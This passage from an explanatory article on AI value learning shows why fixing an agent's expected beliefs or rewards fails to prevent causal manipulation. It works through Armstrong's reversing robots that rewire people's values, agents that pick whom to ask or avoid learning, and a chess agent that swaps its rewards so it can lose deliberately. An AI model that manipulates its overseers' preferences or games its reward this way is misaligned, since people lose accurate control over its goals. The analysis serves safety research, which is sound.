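# Why constraints on an agent's expectations fail to constrain its causal influence

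## What is the difference between fixing an agent's expectations and limiting its influence?

It is hard to write down in advance the goal that an AI system's designers and users intend, so many systems learn it from people who answer questions, rate outputs, correct mistakes or press an off switch. A system that acts on a goal while still learning it can sometimes score better by influencing the people it learns from. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) observe in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that human feedback itself then becomes a target for optimisation.

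Several proposed safeguards are expectation constraints, which fix a probability-weighted average (of a belief, a reward function or a payoff) whatever the agent does. They are meant to keep an agent that can't shift the average from steering the people involved. Other safeguards limit causal influence. An agent influences a person in this sense if acting differently would have changed that person, with everything outside the agent's control staying the same. An agent can satisfy an expectation constraint exactly and still decide the outcome on every occasion.

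### Policies and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions and receives observations. Armstrong and colleagues write its entire interaction with the world as a history, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, of alternating actions and observations. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible next action, after every history so far. A reward function assigns a number to each complete history. A utility function, the older term from economics and philosophy, assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

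Agents rarely know which outcome an act will bring. Expected utility theory handles this by weighting the utility U(o) of each outcome o by P_A(o), the probability of that outcome if the agent performs act A:

EU(A) = Σₒ P_A(o) U(o)

Expected utility theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry, which averages 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the chance of rain were 0.5, both acts would have an expected utility of 5, and an agent that maximises expected utility would have no preference between them, even though leaving the umbrella at home never yields 5.

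An agent may also be unsure which utility function is right, and can then assign each of several candidates a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A household robot might give credence 0.5 to a utility function v on which its owner wants the desk tidied, and 0.5 to a function w on which she wants her papers left alone. When she answers a question about the desk, the robot revises both credences. Armstrong (2014), in *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, calls this kind of updating "value loading".

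### Conservation of expected evidence

Ordinary beliefs about facts already obey an expectation constraint. Call an agent's probability for a hypothesis H before it sees some evidence its prior, and the probability afterwards its posterior. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave that name to the law that the expected posterior must equal the prior. The proof takes two lines, where E is the event that the evidence turns up:

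P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not-E) P(not-E)

The right-hand side of the second line is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability. So if an agent thinks it will probably find weak evidence for its theory, it must also think there is a small chance of finding strong evidence against it. No plan for gathering evidence can raise the agent's expected confidence in a fixed proposition.

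This average covers both the cases where H is true and the cases where it is false. In an example from Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, H starts with a probability of 0.50. Its expected posterior is 0.60 if it is true and 0.40 if its rival is true, which averages to 0.50. Honest learning therefore moves belief towards the truth on average, even though the learner cannot predict which direction that will be.

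The law leaves a great deal of room for influence, according to the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their leading example, a prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge convicts only if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must report the full result.

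With no investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfectly revealing investigation makes her certain of each defendant's guilt or innocence, so she convicts the 30 percent who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts. She knows that the other 40 defendants are innocent. Her average belief in guilt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as with the revealing investigation or with none, but the conviction rate is 60 percent instead of 30 or 0. The judge reasons perfectly throughout, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

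Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this latitude is general. For any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some honestly reported investigation produces it. They also show when the prosecutor benefits from this latitude. If his payoff were linear in the judge's belief, fixing her average belief would fix his average payoff, and he would gain nothing by choosing the investigation. He gains because his payoff jumps when her belief reaches 0.5. Most human decisions that affect an AI system (approve or reject, leave running or shut down) have a similar threshold.

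The law of conservation of expected evidence also has a limited scope, which matters for agents that learn values. In *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* (2014), Armstrong points out that it covers only facts that do not depend on the agent's decisions. An agent cannot plan to change its estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy held last year, but a sufficiently powerful one could plan to change its estimate for next year by building or destroying pulsars.

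An agent that learns its values by asking people can influence what those values turn out to be. Armstrong's example is a child who wants a cookie and is fairly sure that any parent would forbid taking it. The child values leaving the cookie at 0, taking it without having asked at 1, and taking it after a refusal at −1. So the child takes the cookie without asking. This violates neither probability theory nor expected utility theory. The problem is that, for the child, whether taking the cookie is wrong depends on whether the child asks. Designers who want a learner to treat its values as independent of its own choices have to add that as a further requirement. One natural way is to require that the average of the values it might learn be the same whatever it chooses to do.

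### Observing, intervening and imagining

Describing influence requires a different tool, because two variables can be strongly correlated even when neither influences the other. *Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. The deficiency makes her likely to grab a banana on her way to work and likely to get a migraine. A causal graph represents each variable as a node and each direct causal relation as an arrow from cause to effect. In Cheryl's graph, one arrow runs from deficiency to banana and another from deficiency to migraine, but no arrow joins banana and migraine. She has the deficiency on 20 percent of days. On those days, the banana and the migraine each have a probability of 0.9, and on other days each has a probability of 0.1.

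A colleague who sees Cheryl eating a banana should put the probability of a migraine at about 0.65. If he sees her without one, he should put it at about 0.12. In both cases he is observing her, and the banana matters only as a sign of the deficiency.

Now suppose the colleague makes Cheryl eat a banana every morning, whatever her potassium level. This is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(banana = yes). It sets the variable from outside and cuts the arrow that normally leads into it, so whether she eats a banana no longer gives any information about her potassium. The probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, the same as if the colleague took all her bananas away.

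A counterfactual concerns what would have happened on a particular occasion had something been different. Suppose Cheryl ate a banana this morning and now has a migraine. Would she have had the migraine without the banana? The standard method is to infer the background conditions from what happened, change whether she ate the banana, and recompute the rest. Since the migraine depends on the deficiency and on other conditions that the banana does not affect, she would still have had it, with probability 1. The three kinds of question about the banana and the migraine have given probabilities of 0.65, 0.26 and 1. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) presents these kinds of question as the layers of "Pearl's Causal Hierarchy", which it calls seeing, doing and imagining.

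*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) defines causal influence using X_d, the value that a variable X would take if the agent made decision d, with all background conditions unchanged. The agent can influence X if X_d changes with d under some background conditions. If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to X, then X_d is the same for every d, and the agent cannot influence X. Cheryl's breakfast, for example, has no influence on her migraine, however well it predicts it.

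### What an average leaves open

Take a fair coin and a lamp whose brightness runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (fully lit). An engineer can connect them in several ways that all give an average brightness of one half.

| Wiring | Average brightness | Brightness under do(coin = heads) | Brightness under do(coin = tails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching: lit on heads, dark on tails | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed: dark on heads, lit on tails | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
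| Separate: follows a second, hidden coin | 1/2 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Dimmed: always half lit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The matching and reversed lamps are fully lit equally often, but their brightness differs on every toss because they pair it with the coin's result in opposite ways. The separate and dimmed lamps have the same average brightness under either intervention but a very different spread. The matching and separate lamps have different mechanisms, although logs of their brightness look the same. Someone can tell them apart by forcing the coin to land heads, because the matching lamp then always lights while the separate lamp keeps varying.

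Suppose an agent controls the wiring. Before each toss, it chooses either a = 0, which keeps the matching arrangement, or a = 1, which reverses it. A designer requires that expected brightness not depend on the agent's choice. This condition holds exactly, because the average is 1/2 either way. But for either result of the toss, the agent's choice fully determines whether the lamp is on or off, and the opposite choice would have put it in the opposite state.

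The algebra is short. Write L_a(ε) for the brightness that results from choice a when the background conditions are ε. Then

E[L_a] = Σ_ε P(ε) L_a(ε)

An expectation constraint requires this sum to be the same for every a, while absence of influence requires each term L_a(ε) to be the same for every a. Absence of influence therefore implies a fixed expectation, but the converse does not hold, because changes in different terms can cancel.

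Fixing the average brightness also doesn't remove the agent's reason to interfere. Suppose the agent receives a utility of 1 whenever the lamp and coin disagree, and 0 otherwise. Reversing the wiring has an expected utility of 1 and leaving it alone has an expected utility of 0, yet both satisfy the designer's condition. The agent's utility depends on brightness and the coin together, but the condition covers only brightness.

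Fixing more statistics usually still leaves causal influence undetermined. Suppose X and Z are correlated, but the correlation vanishes once Y is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this pattern fits a chain from X through Y to Z, the same chain in reverse, and a graph in which Y causes both X and Z. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that for almost all causal models, observational data do not settle what would happen under intervention. Fixing an expectation fixes only a single average, which carries far less information than the full set of observational probabilities.

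Designers have good reasons to constrain averages. They can write the constraint into the reward function as one equation, using probabilities and utilities the agent already computes. They don't have to define "manipulation" or decide when a warmly worded question becomes pressure. A causal constraint needs a causal model of the person, which observational data alone usually can't supply. The agent also chooses by expected utility, so making an expectation equal across its options seems to remove its motive to exert influence. That argument holds when the agent's payoff is a linear function of the constrained quantity and depends on nothing else the agent can affect. It doesn't cover the prosecutor, whose payoff has a threshold, or the lamp agent, whose payoff also depends on the coin.

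Alignment researchers have applied the idea to beliefs about values, payoffs and predictions. With unbiased updates, the agent's expected future credence in each candidate utility function must equal its present credence. Armstrong (2016) pointed out in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* that this condition still allows an AI to rewire the people it questions. With balanced payoffs, the designer adjusts the agent's rewards so that it expects the same value whether or not some event, such as its own shutdown, happens. With calibrated forecasts, events that a forecaster gives a 70 percent probability must happen 70 percent of the time.

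## Can an agent with unbiased value updates still rewire the people it learns from?

An agent that learns its values while it operates already has some values, and these affect how it learns. It can manipulate the learning process so that its future values suit its current ones. Armstrong (2015) calls this "motivated value selection" in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*.

If an agent updates its values by asking people questions, and it has a good model of those people, it has many ways to get the answer it prefers. It can choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or word the question ambiguously. If it will generalise from simple cases, it can also pick the ones that generalise the way it wants. For example, people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing one person in front of the train, although the two cases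 are formally similar. In more extreme cases, Armstrong adds, the agent could bribe or threaten a respondent, or take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself. His earlier post *Proper value learning through indifference* (2014) mentions that even the order in which an agent processes its evidence may tilt the values it ends up with, and that its programmers would find this hard to detect.

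### The problem that the condition solves

Armstrong works through the problem with a deliberately absurd example, "Cake or Death", named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent gives credence 0.5 to a utility function that counts cakes and 0.5 to one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before doing either it can ask its programmer, at no cost, which is right, and the answer settles the matter. The agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

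Σ_w P(w | e, a) Σ_u u(w) P(C(u) | w)

where w runs over possible worlds, e is the evidence so far, and C(u) is the statement that utility function u is the correct one.

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it will fully value whichever it does. The expected value of asking is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, as Armstrong calculated in an earlier forum post, *Cake, or death!*, so the agent asks.

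Now suppose the agent has worked out from past observations that the programmer would answer "cake". Asking is certain to lead to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, which the agent still values at 1.5 because it changes its credences when it hears an answer, but not when it knows what the answer would be. It therefore doesn't ask, and causes three deaths. If it could make three cakes or one death instead, the same agent would sacrifice some utility to have someone confirm that cake is right.

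Armstrong's remedy is to require, for every candidate utility function u and every action a, that

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

This is conservation of expected ethics, with the expected future credence on the left and the present one on the right. An agent that knows the programmer would say "cake" must therefore already give cake a credence of 1. It will bake the cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. The agent can still learn when it doesn't know what the programmer will say. Asking then moves its credence in cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, and the condition only requires it to consider both results equally likely.

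### Five actions that all pass

In his 2016 post, Armstrong imagined an AI that considers two utility functions, v and w, equally likely and learns which is correct from human answers. He listed five things that it could do without violating the condition:

1. Not ask.
2. Ask casually.
3. Ask emphatically.
4. Build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other.
5. Build a robot that works out which answer people are going to give, then rewires them to give the opposite one.

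Suppose that one person leans to v or to w with probability 1/2 each, and that the agent takes her answer at face value, so its credence in v becomes 1 if she says "v" and 0 if she says "w". If the agent doesn't ask, its credence stays at 1/2. If it asks, she reports her leaning, and its expected credence is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. The expected credence is also 1/2 if the agent first resets her leaning by tossing a fair coin, or reverses it, because she still gives each answer half the time.

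An emphatic question passes if it changes as many answers in one direction as in the other. For example, the expected credence in v stays at 1/2 if the question makes one in ten people of each leaning switch, but it rises to 0.55, and the question fails, if one in ten w-leaners switch and no v-leaners do.

Two further quantities describe what happens to the person's original leaning, H, on its way to becoming her answer, Y. One is the probability that they match. The other is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much the answer reveals about the leaning to someone who knows which action the agent took:

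I(H; Y) = Σ P(h, y) log₂ [P(h, y) / (P(h) P(y))]

With asking, only two combinations of leaning and answer occur, (v, v) and (w, w), each with probability 1/2. Each contributes 1/2 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1/2, for a total of 1 bit. Reversal also produces only two combinations, (v, w) and (w, v), and the total is again 1 bit. With random rewiring, all four combinations have probability 1/4, so every logarithm is zero and the answer provides 0 bits of information about the leaning.

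| Action | Expected credence in v | Chance that the answer matches the original leaning | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1/2 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Rewire at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Rewire to the opposite | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit |

Requiring the answer to be informative would therefore exclude the random robot but not the reversing one. The match rate separates asking from reversal, but computing it requires a record of the original leaning, and the reversing robot leaves no trace of that leaning in the person. An auditor who interviewed her afterwards would hear her sincerely confirm her new answer. To tell the two actions apart, the auditor has to know what happened between her leaning and her answer. For a person who leans to v, the agent's choice between asking and reversing completely determines whether it later serves v or w.

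### Why an agent would bother

Conservation of expected ethics removes one motive for manipulation, which is to make a convenient utility function more probable overall, but it leaves others. Armstrong's 2017 post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes agents that randomise their preferences as a kind of artificial learning when real learning is slow or incomplete. Suppose that an agent can get a utility of 10 once it is certain of either v or w, but only 5 if it has to act while undecided, and that waiting for a human answer reduces its utility by 3. Waiting then yields 7, while rewiring the human at random yields 10 because it gives the agent certainty at once.

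An agent has a motive to reverse people's values when those values are related to something else it cares about, such as how hard they are to satisfy. Armstrong had already found a problem of this kind in 2015. In his variant of Cake or Death, the agent can make either three of an easy option or one of a hard option, and it will learn whether cake or death is the easy one before it acts. Without further information, it will make three of the easy option, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the hard option is the moral one, it will make one of that instead, for a utility of 1, so it prefers not to hear. Cake and death are symmetric here, so the agent's expected credence in each is 0.5 whatever it does, and the condition holds. A reversing robot would help this agent even more, because switching the programmer's values from the hard option to the easy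 one would raise the agent's utility from 1 to 3.

Armstrong responded with a stronger condition. For any fact h,

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

Let h be the fact that the person originally leaned towards v. Given h, the expected credence in v is 1 if the agent asks the person, 1/2 if it rewires them at random, and 0 if it reverses their leaning. The stronger condition requires each of these values to equal P(C(v) | h). They differ, so a learning process that allows all three actions violates the condition.

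The stronger condition is an improvement, but Armstrong wrote that it isn't clear how to design an agent that meets it, that it might be too strong to be useful, and that designers might have to restrict the facts it covers. They would then need to keep the person's original leaning among those facts, which requires knowing its place in the causal structure. The condition also doesn't single out asking as the right action. *Reward function learning* (2018) notes that a process which learns what an adult wants and then does the opposite also counts as learning about something outside the agent's control. The 2015 paper moves on to another design, which adjusts the agent's payoffs to make it indifferent to changes in its values.

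### What happens if the agent looks first

The reversal argument has a weak point, because something has to read the person's leaning before changing it. Suppose the agent reads it, sees that she leans toward v, and can still choose between asking her and rewiring her. Its credence in v will become 1 if it asks and 0 if it rewires her. Its present credence can't equal both, so the condition fails at this point.

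Whether this matters depends on when the designer applies the condition. At the start, when the average covers both leanings, a plan to look at her leaning and then reverse it still gives an expected credence of 1/2. Armstrong and colleagues call a process "unriggable" if, after every history, the average is independent of the agent's policy. This includes the history in which the agent has just seen her leaning, so a process that lets the agent look first and then decide whether to reverse it fails the requirement.

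Reversal passes the stricter test in two situations. In the first, the agent commits before anyone observes which way she leans. If it has already built a robot that it can't stop and then sees that she leans to v, it should immediately become certain that she will say "w". Its credence in v drops from 1/2 to 0, but would have risen to 1 had she leaned the other way, so the average stays at 1/2 and no later action can change it. In the second, the robot doesn't share its observation with the agent. The agent then remains at 1/2 until it hears the answer, and can wait until the last moment to decide whether to switch the robot on. Armstrong's fifth action fits either description, since he has the robot do the observing.

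Both situations rely on an exact balance in what the agent believes, and Armstrong argues in a 2021 post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, that such a balance is unstable. A robot that can ask either parent for career advice might expect the same answer, on average, from both. If it finds one parent's diary, those expectations will probably differ, and its learning will then be biased. The same happens here if the agent gets a hint about the person. If the hint raises the probability that she leans towards v to 0.9, asking her gives an expected credence in v of 0.9, while the fair-coin robot gives 0.5 and the reversing robot gives 0.1.

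A designer could use the condition to forbid any action that would make the agent's expected future credence differ from its present credence. When the agent's credence in v is 0.9, this rule blocks both of those robots, but it doesn't block a robot designed to keep the expected credence at 0.9. If 90 of 100 people in the same position lean to v and 10 lean to w, a robot could turn all 10 w-leaners to v and 10 of the v-leaners to w. The answers would still be 90 for v and 10 for w, but the robot would have reversed the values of 20 people.

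That is the most the filter allows. If p is the agent's probability that a person leans to v, then every person turned from v to w has to be offset by one turned from w to v, so the share of people it can reverse is at most

2 × min(p, 1 − p)

This is 100 percent when p is 0.5, 20 percent when p is 0.9, and zero when the agent is certain. The condition therefore protects values the agent already knows but gives little protection to those it is still unsure about, which are the ones it needs to ask about. The agent also has some control over p, since it can commit before it looks or have a machine look on its behalf, and the condition forbids neither. To rule out this kind of deliberate ignorance, a designer would need a further rule about when the agent must look.

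### Would a better model of people be enough?

In the discussion under *Proper value learning through indifference*, a commenter argued that a learner with ordinary probabilistic beliefs about what is really valuable could not distort its own results. Armstrong replied that designers would want it to learn what people would say "freely, unpressured and unmanipulated", and would then have to define those terms. The commenter answered that the natural approach is a model in which not wanting something causes a person to say it is bad. If the learner knew it had produced the statement by pressure or manipulation, it would stop treating the statement as evidence of what the person wants.

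This reply is strong for the robots. A learner that knows about the random robot would ignore the answer and stay at 1/2, so random rewiring would gain it nothing. A learner that knows about the reversing robot would read "w" as evidence for v. Because the mutual information is a full bit, it could recover the original leaning every time.

Another participant objected that it may be difficult to decide where an intervention acts when modelling a person's mind. The commenter thought that designers would not need a full definition of pressure, because it would be enough to describe some environment free of it. If that can be done, a causal model of where answers come from protects the learner from these robots, without any help from conservation of expected ethics.

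Ordinary conversation is harder to model than a rewiring robot. In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong says that three things happen when an AI asks a human about their preferences: the AI learns about them, the human learns about them too, and the human forms new ones. He considers the third essential, because human preferences are messy and incomplete, and he knows of no clear line between manipulating people and helping them sort out what they want. On this view, the human often has no settled preference for the answer to match. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by proposing that people's "meta-preferences" about how they themselves may change should limit how far a system may shift what they want or believe.

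### An older relative in philosophy

In a comment on Armstrong's 2016 post, the researcher Ryan Carey pointed out that philosophers already had a name for roughly the same condition. He identified it with "Weak Desire Reflection", a principle that comes from Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*. Arntzenius starts from a principle of Bas van Fraassen's, which he calls Belief Reflection and which has the same form as conservation of expected evidence. Desire Reflection is the counterpart for how desirable a person finds something:

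Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)]

where the subscripts mark an earlier and a later time. People may still foresee that their tastes will change. Someone can prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. She violates the principle if she wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch. A merchant could exploit a conflict like this by charging her once to change her order and again to change it back.

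The weak version only prohibits violations that arise purely from learning new evidence. Arntzenius defends it by imagining a friend who shares your initial beliefs and your utilities but has more information. The friend can't pass the information on, but he can advise you how to act, and surely you should take his advice. Your future self, once she has learned more, is in the same position as the friend.

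Arntzenius wanted the principle in order to settle a dispute about rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, Mary can take box A alone or boxes A and B together. Box B holds $1. A predictor who is right 90 percent of the time has put $10 in box A if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Under evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about its outcome, the expected value of taking A alone is 0.9 × $10 = $9, and that of taking both is 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. But suppose Mary will see inside the boxes after entering her choice on a computer. If A is empty, the two boxes together are worth $1 and A alone is worth $0. If A holds $10, the two together are worth $11 and A alone is worth $10. Either way she will wish she had taken both, and she knows this in advance, so evidential decision theory violates Weak Desire Reflection.

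Causal decision theory satisfies it. An agent following the theory first works out what each act would bring about in each possible causal situation (here, $0 or $10 in box A), then averages the results, weighted by its credence in each situation. Looking inside the boxes can change only those credences, which already obey Belief Reflection.

Philosophers dispute the reflection principle itself. In a 2008 post, *Desire Reflection*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes Mary, who can pay $1 for a ticket with a 50 percent chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 0.0001 chance of winning without a ticket. She buys one. Later, having forgotten whether she did, she learns whether she won. Either way, she will hope that she saved the dollar, even though her earlier preference for buying was rational. In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* (2021), Schwarz concludes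 that reflection fails for preferences about how welcome the news of an act would be, but remains plausible for preferences about which act is worth choosing.

The lottery result comes after Mary's decision and partly depends on it. When outcomes involve chance, Arntzenius's proof that causal decision theory satisfies the principle covers only evidence about the world before the act. His argument from the better-informed friend also assumes that the later self has learned something the earlier self didn't know. If an agent rewires someone at random and then takes her answer at face value, it becomes more certain without learning anything about what she originally wanted.

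## Can a learning process be impossible to bias and still be open to manipulation?

The reversing robot satisfies conservation of expected ethics because the changes it makes to people's values cancel out on average. To identify which learning processes allow such a plan, Armstrong and colleagues define two properties, unriggability and uninfluenceability, and prove how they are related. An agent can't push an unriggable process towards the reward function it would find easiest to satisfy, but it can sometimes reverse what the process learns.

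### Rigging and influence defined

In the paper's model, an environment μ gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior over the possible environments. A reward-function learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R after each complete history h. This definition is deliberately loose. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, his summary of the paper, Armstrong concedes that it includes an AI that writes down its own reward function and then obeys it.

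A weighted average of reward functions is itself a reward function. Write e(h) for the average that the agent holds at the end of history h:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) R

The process is unriggable if, from every partial history, the expected value of e(h) is the same under every policy. If there are only two reward functions, the agent can't change the expected probability of either.

The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment. Formally, there must be a rule that gives each environment a probability P(R | μ) for each reward function, such that for every complete history

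P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

If a learning process is uninfluenceable, all of the agent's uncertainty about its goal is uncertainty about which environment it is in. The agent's policy affects how much it finds out, but by conservation of expected evidence, the expected value of P(μ | h) always equals the present probability of μ. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "uninfluenceable" differently, for processes whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to unriggability.

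### A child asks for career advice

In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts the reward function R_B, which yields a reward of 10. If it is "doctor", the child adopts R_D, which yields only 1, because reward is easier to obtain in banking. There are four possible worlds, one for each combination of answers the two parents would give. Whether the learning process can be biased or manipulated depends on how likely the child thinks each world is.

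| World | Mother's answer | Father's answer | Prior: parents agree | Prior: parents independent | Prior: parents known to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | Banker | Banker | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| BD | Banker | Doctor | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| DB | Doctor | Banker | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| DD | Doctor | Doctor | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Chance of R_B after asking the mother | | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chance of R_B after asking the father | | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

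If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. The rule assigns R_B to world BB and R_D to world DD, and asking either parent reveals which world the child is in.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. The child gets 10 by asking the mother or 1 by asking the father.

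If the parents' answers are independent, the chance of R_B is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable. Suppose it were not, so that some rule assigned reward functions to worlds in the required way. When the mother says "banker", the child is certain of R_B, and worlds BB and BD remain equally likely. The probabilities that the rule gives to R_B in those two worlds must therefore average 1, so both must be 1, including the one for BD. When the father says "doctor", the child is certain of R_D, and worlds BD and DD remain. By the same argument, the rule gives R_D probability 1 in world BD. R_B and R_D can't both have probability 1 in the same world, so no such rule exists.

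World BD causes the trouble because the child's choice of parent decides the outcome there, as it also does, in the opposite direction, in world DB. The chance of R_B is P(BB) + P(BD) after asking the mother and P(BB) + P(DB) after asking the father, so the process is unriggable exactly when BD and DB are equally likely. Both could have a probability of 1/2, in which case the child knows that the parents always disagree but has no idea which of them favours banking. The learning process is then unriggable, even though the child's choice of whom to ask determines the answer every time.

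Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested a parallel with statistics. An individual treatment effect is the difference a treatment makes to one patient, and an average treatment effect is the mean of those differences across a population. Uninfluenceability resembles a requirement that the agent's decision have zero individual effect on the reward function, and unriggability resembles a requirement that it have zero average effect. In the table, asking the father instead of the mother changes the probability of R_B by 0 in worlds BB and DD, by −1 in BD and by +1 in DB. With independent parents, these changes average to zero, although two of the four are as large as they can be.

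The child with independent parents expects 5.5 from asking either of them, so it has no reason yet to prefer one. A very small difference between the two options would give it a reason. Armstrong's *Reward function learning: the learning process* describes a household robot that can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. The infant answers at random, and the robot accepts the first answer it hears. All four combinations of answers are equally likely, so the process is unriggable. The robot asks the infant because the infant is one square closer than the adult.

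### Losing at chess on purpose

In the infant example, the household doesn't get a good answer, but the robot isn't trying to get a bad one. In the paper's chess example, the agent does better by reversing its goal. A coin toss decides which side the agent will play. On heads, it plays white with the reward function R_white, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black with R_black = 1 − R_white, which is 1 if black wins or the game is a draw. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without changing which side it will play.

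The agent gets R_white on heads if it leaves the rewards alone, and on tails if it swaps them. Either way, R_white and R_black each have probability 1/2. Because the agent also has no control over its reward function after the toss, the process is unriggable.

Suppose the opponent is equally skilled, and white wins with probability w when both sides try. Without the swap, the agent expects a reward of w as white and 1 − w as black, which averages to exactly 0.5. After the swap, it earns a point if it plays white and doesn't win, or plays black and loses. Losing to a competent opponent who wants to win is easy, so the agent expects a reward close to 1. It will therefore swap the rewards and deliberately lose every game, even though the designer's condition holds exactly.

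### Where the extra reward comes from

The reason lies in how the agent scores its policies. Its value for a policy π adds up the reward functions it might learn, each weighted by its probability at the end of the history:

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

Armstrong explains in *Reward function learning: the value function* that the weights come from the end of the history because an agent that scored each step by its reward function at the time would keep changing its goal to suit its next action. He describes a robot that pulls a lever to make cooking its task, cooks two pizzas, pulls another lever to make washing its task, and then cleans the floor, collecting reward for both.

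For a single reward function R, the value formula takes the average, over histories, of the product of P(R | h) and R(h). The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. So

V(π) = Σ_R { E[P(R | h)] × E[R(h)] + Cov(P(R | h), R(h)) }

where the averages and the covariance are those that result from policy π. With two reward functions, unriggability fixes E[P(R | h)], the expected probability of learning R. It puts no limit on the covariance, which the agent can raise by arranging to be judged by R in just those histories where R pays well.

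The chess agent does that. To keep the numbers simple, assume that white wins half of the games in which both sides try to win, and that the agent always succeeds when it tries to lose.

| Quantity | Rewards left alone | Rewards swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Expected probability of R_white | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected payoff of R_white | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Product of the two | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Covariance | 0 | 1/4 |
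| Contribution of R_white to the value | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total value, including R_black | 1/2 | 1 |

After the swap, white wins whenever the coin lands tails, which is also when the agent holds R_white. White still wins half of all games, so an auditor who tracked the probability and average payoff of each reward function would notice no change. The whole gain comes from the covariance between which side wins and which reward function the agent holds. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which is 1/2 × 1/2 here, and the swap reaches that maximum.

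Forbidding the agent from raising the covariance would also rule out honest learning, which gains value in the same way. Asking its programmer raised the Cake or Death agent's value from 1.5 to 2. If the agent doesn't ask, both covariances are zero. If it asks and does as it is told, the covariances add up to 1, and so do the products of the averages. Asking helps only because the agent then bakes cakes in the histories where cake is right. The covariance is just as useful to an agent that discovers what people want and acts on it as to one that arranges for people to want what it has done, and the formula has no term that distinguishes the two.

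Rohin Shah described this gap in the Alignment Newsletter when the paper came out. In his example, a student, Sandra, must find out a project's deadline from her teacher, Trisha. Sandra doesn't know in advance which projects are easy, but she could manipulate Trisha into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects. The overall mix of early and late deadlines would stay the same, so the process would be unriggable. Shah thought the process would probably count as uninfluenceable too, depending on the exact formalisation.

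### What unriggability does prevent

A riggable process can lead to worse behaviour than this. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point under both reward functions.

| Action | Payoff under R_B | Payoff under R_D | Reward function learned | Payoff the child counts |
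|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

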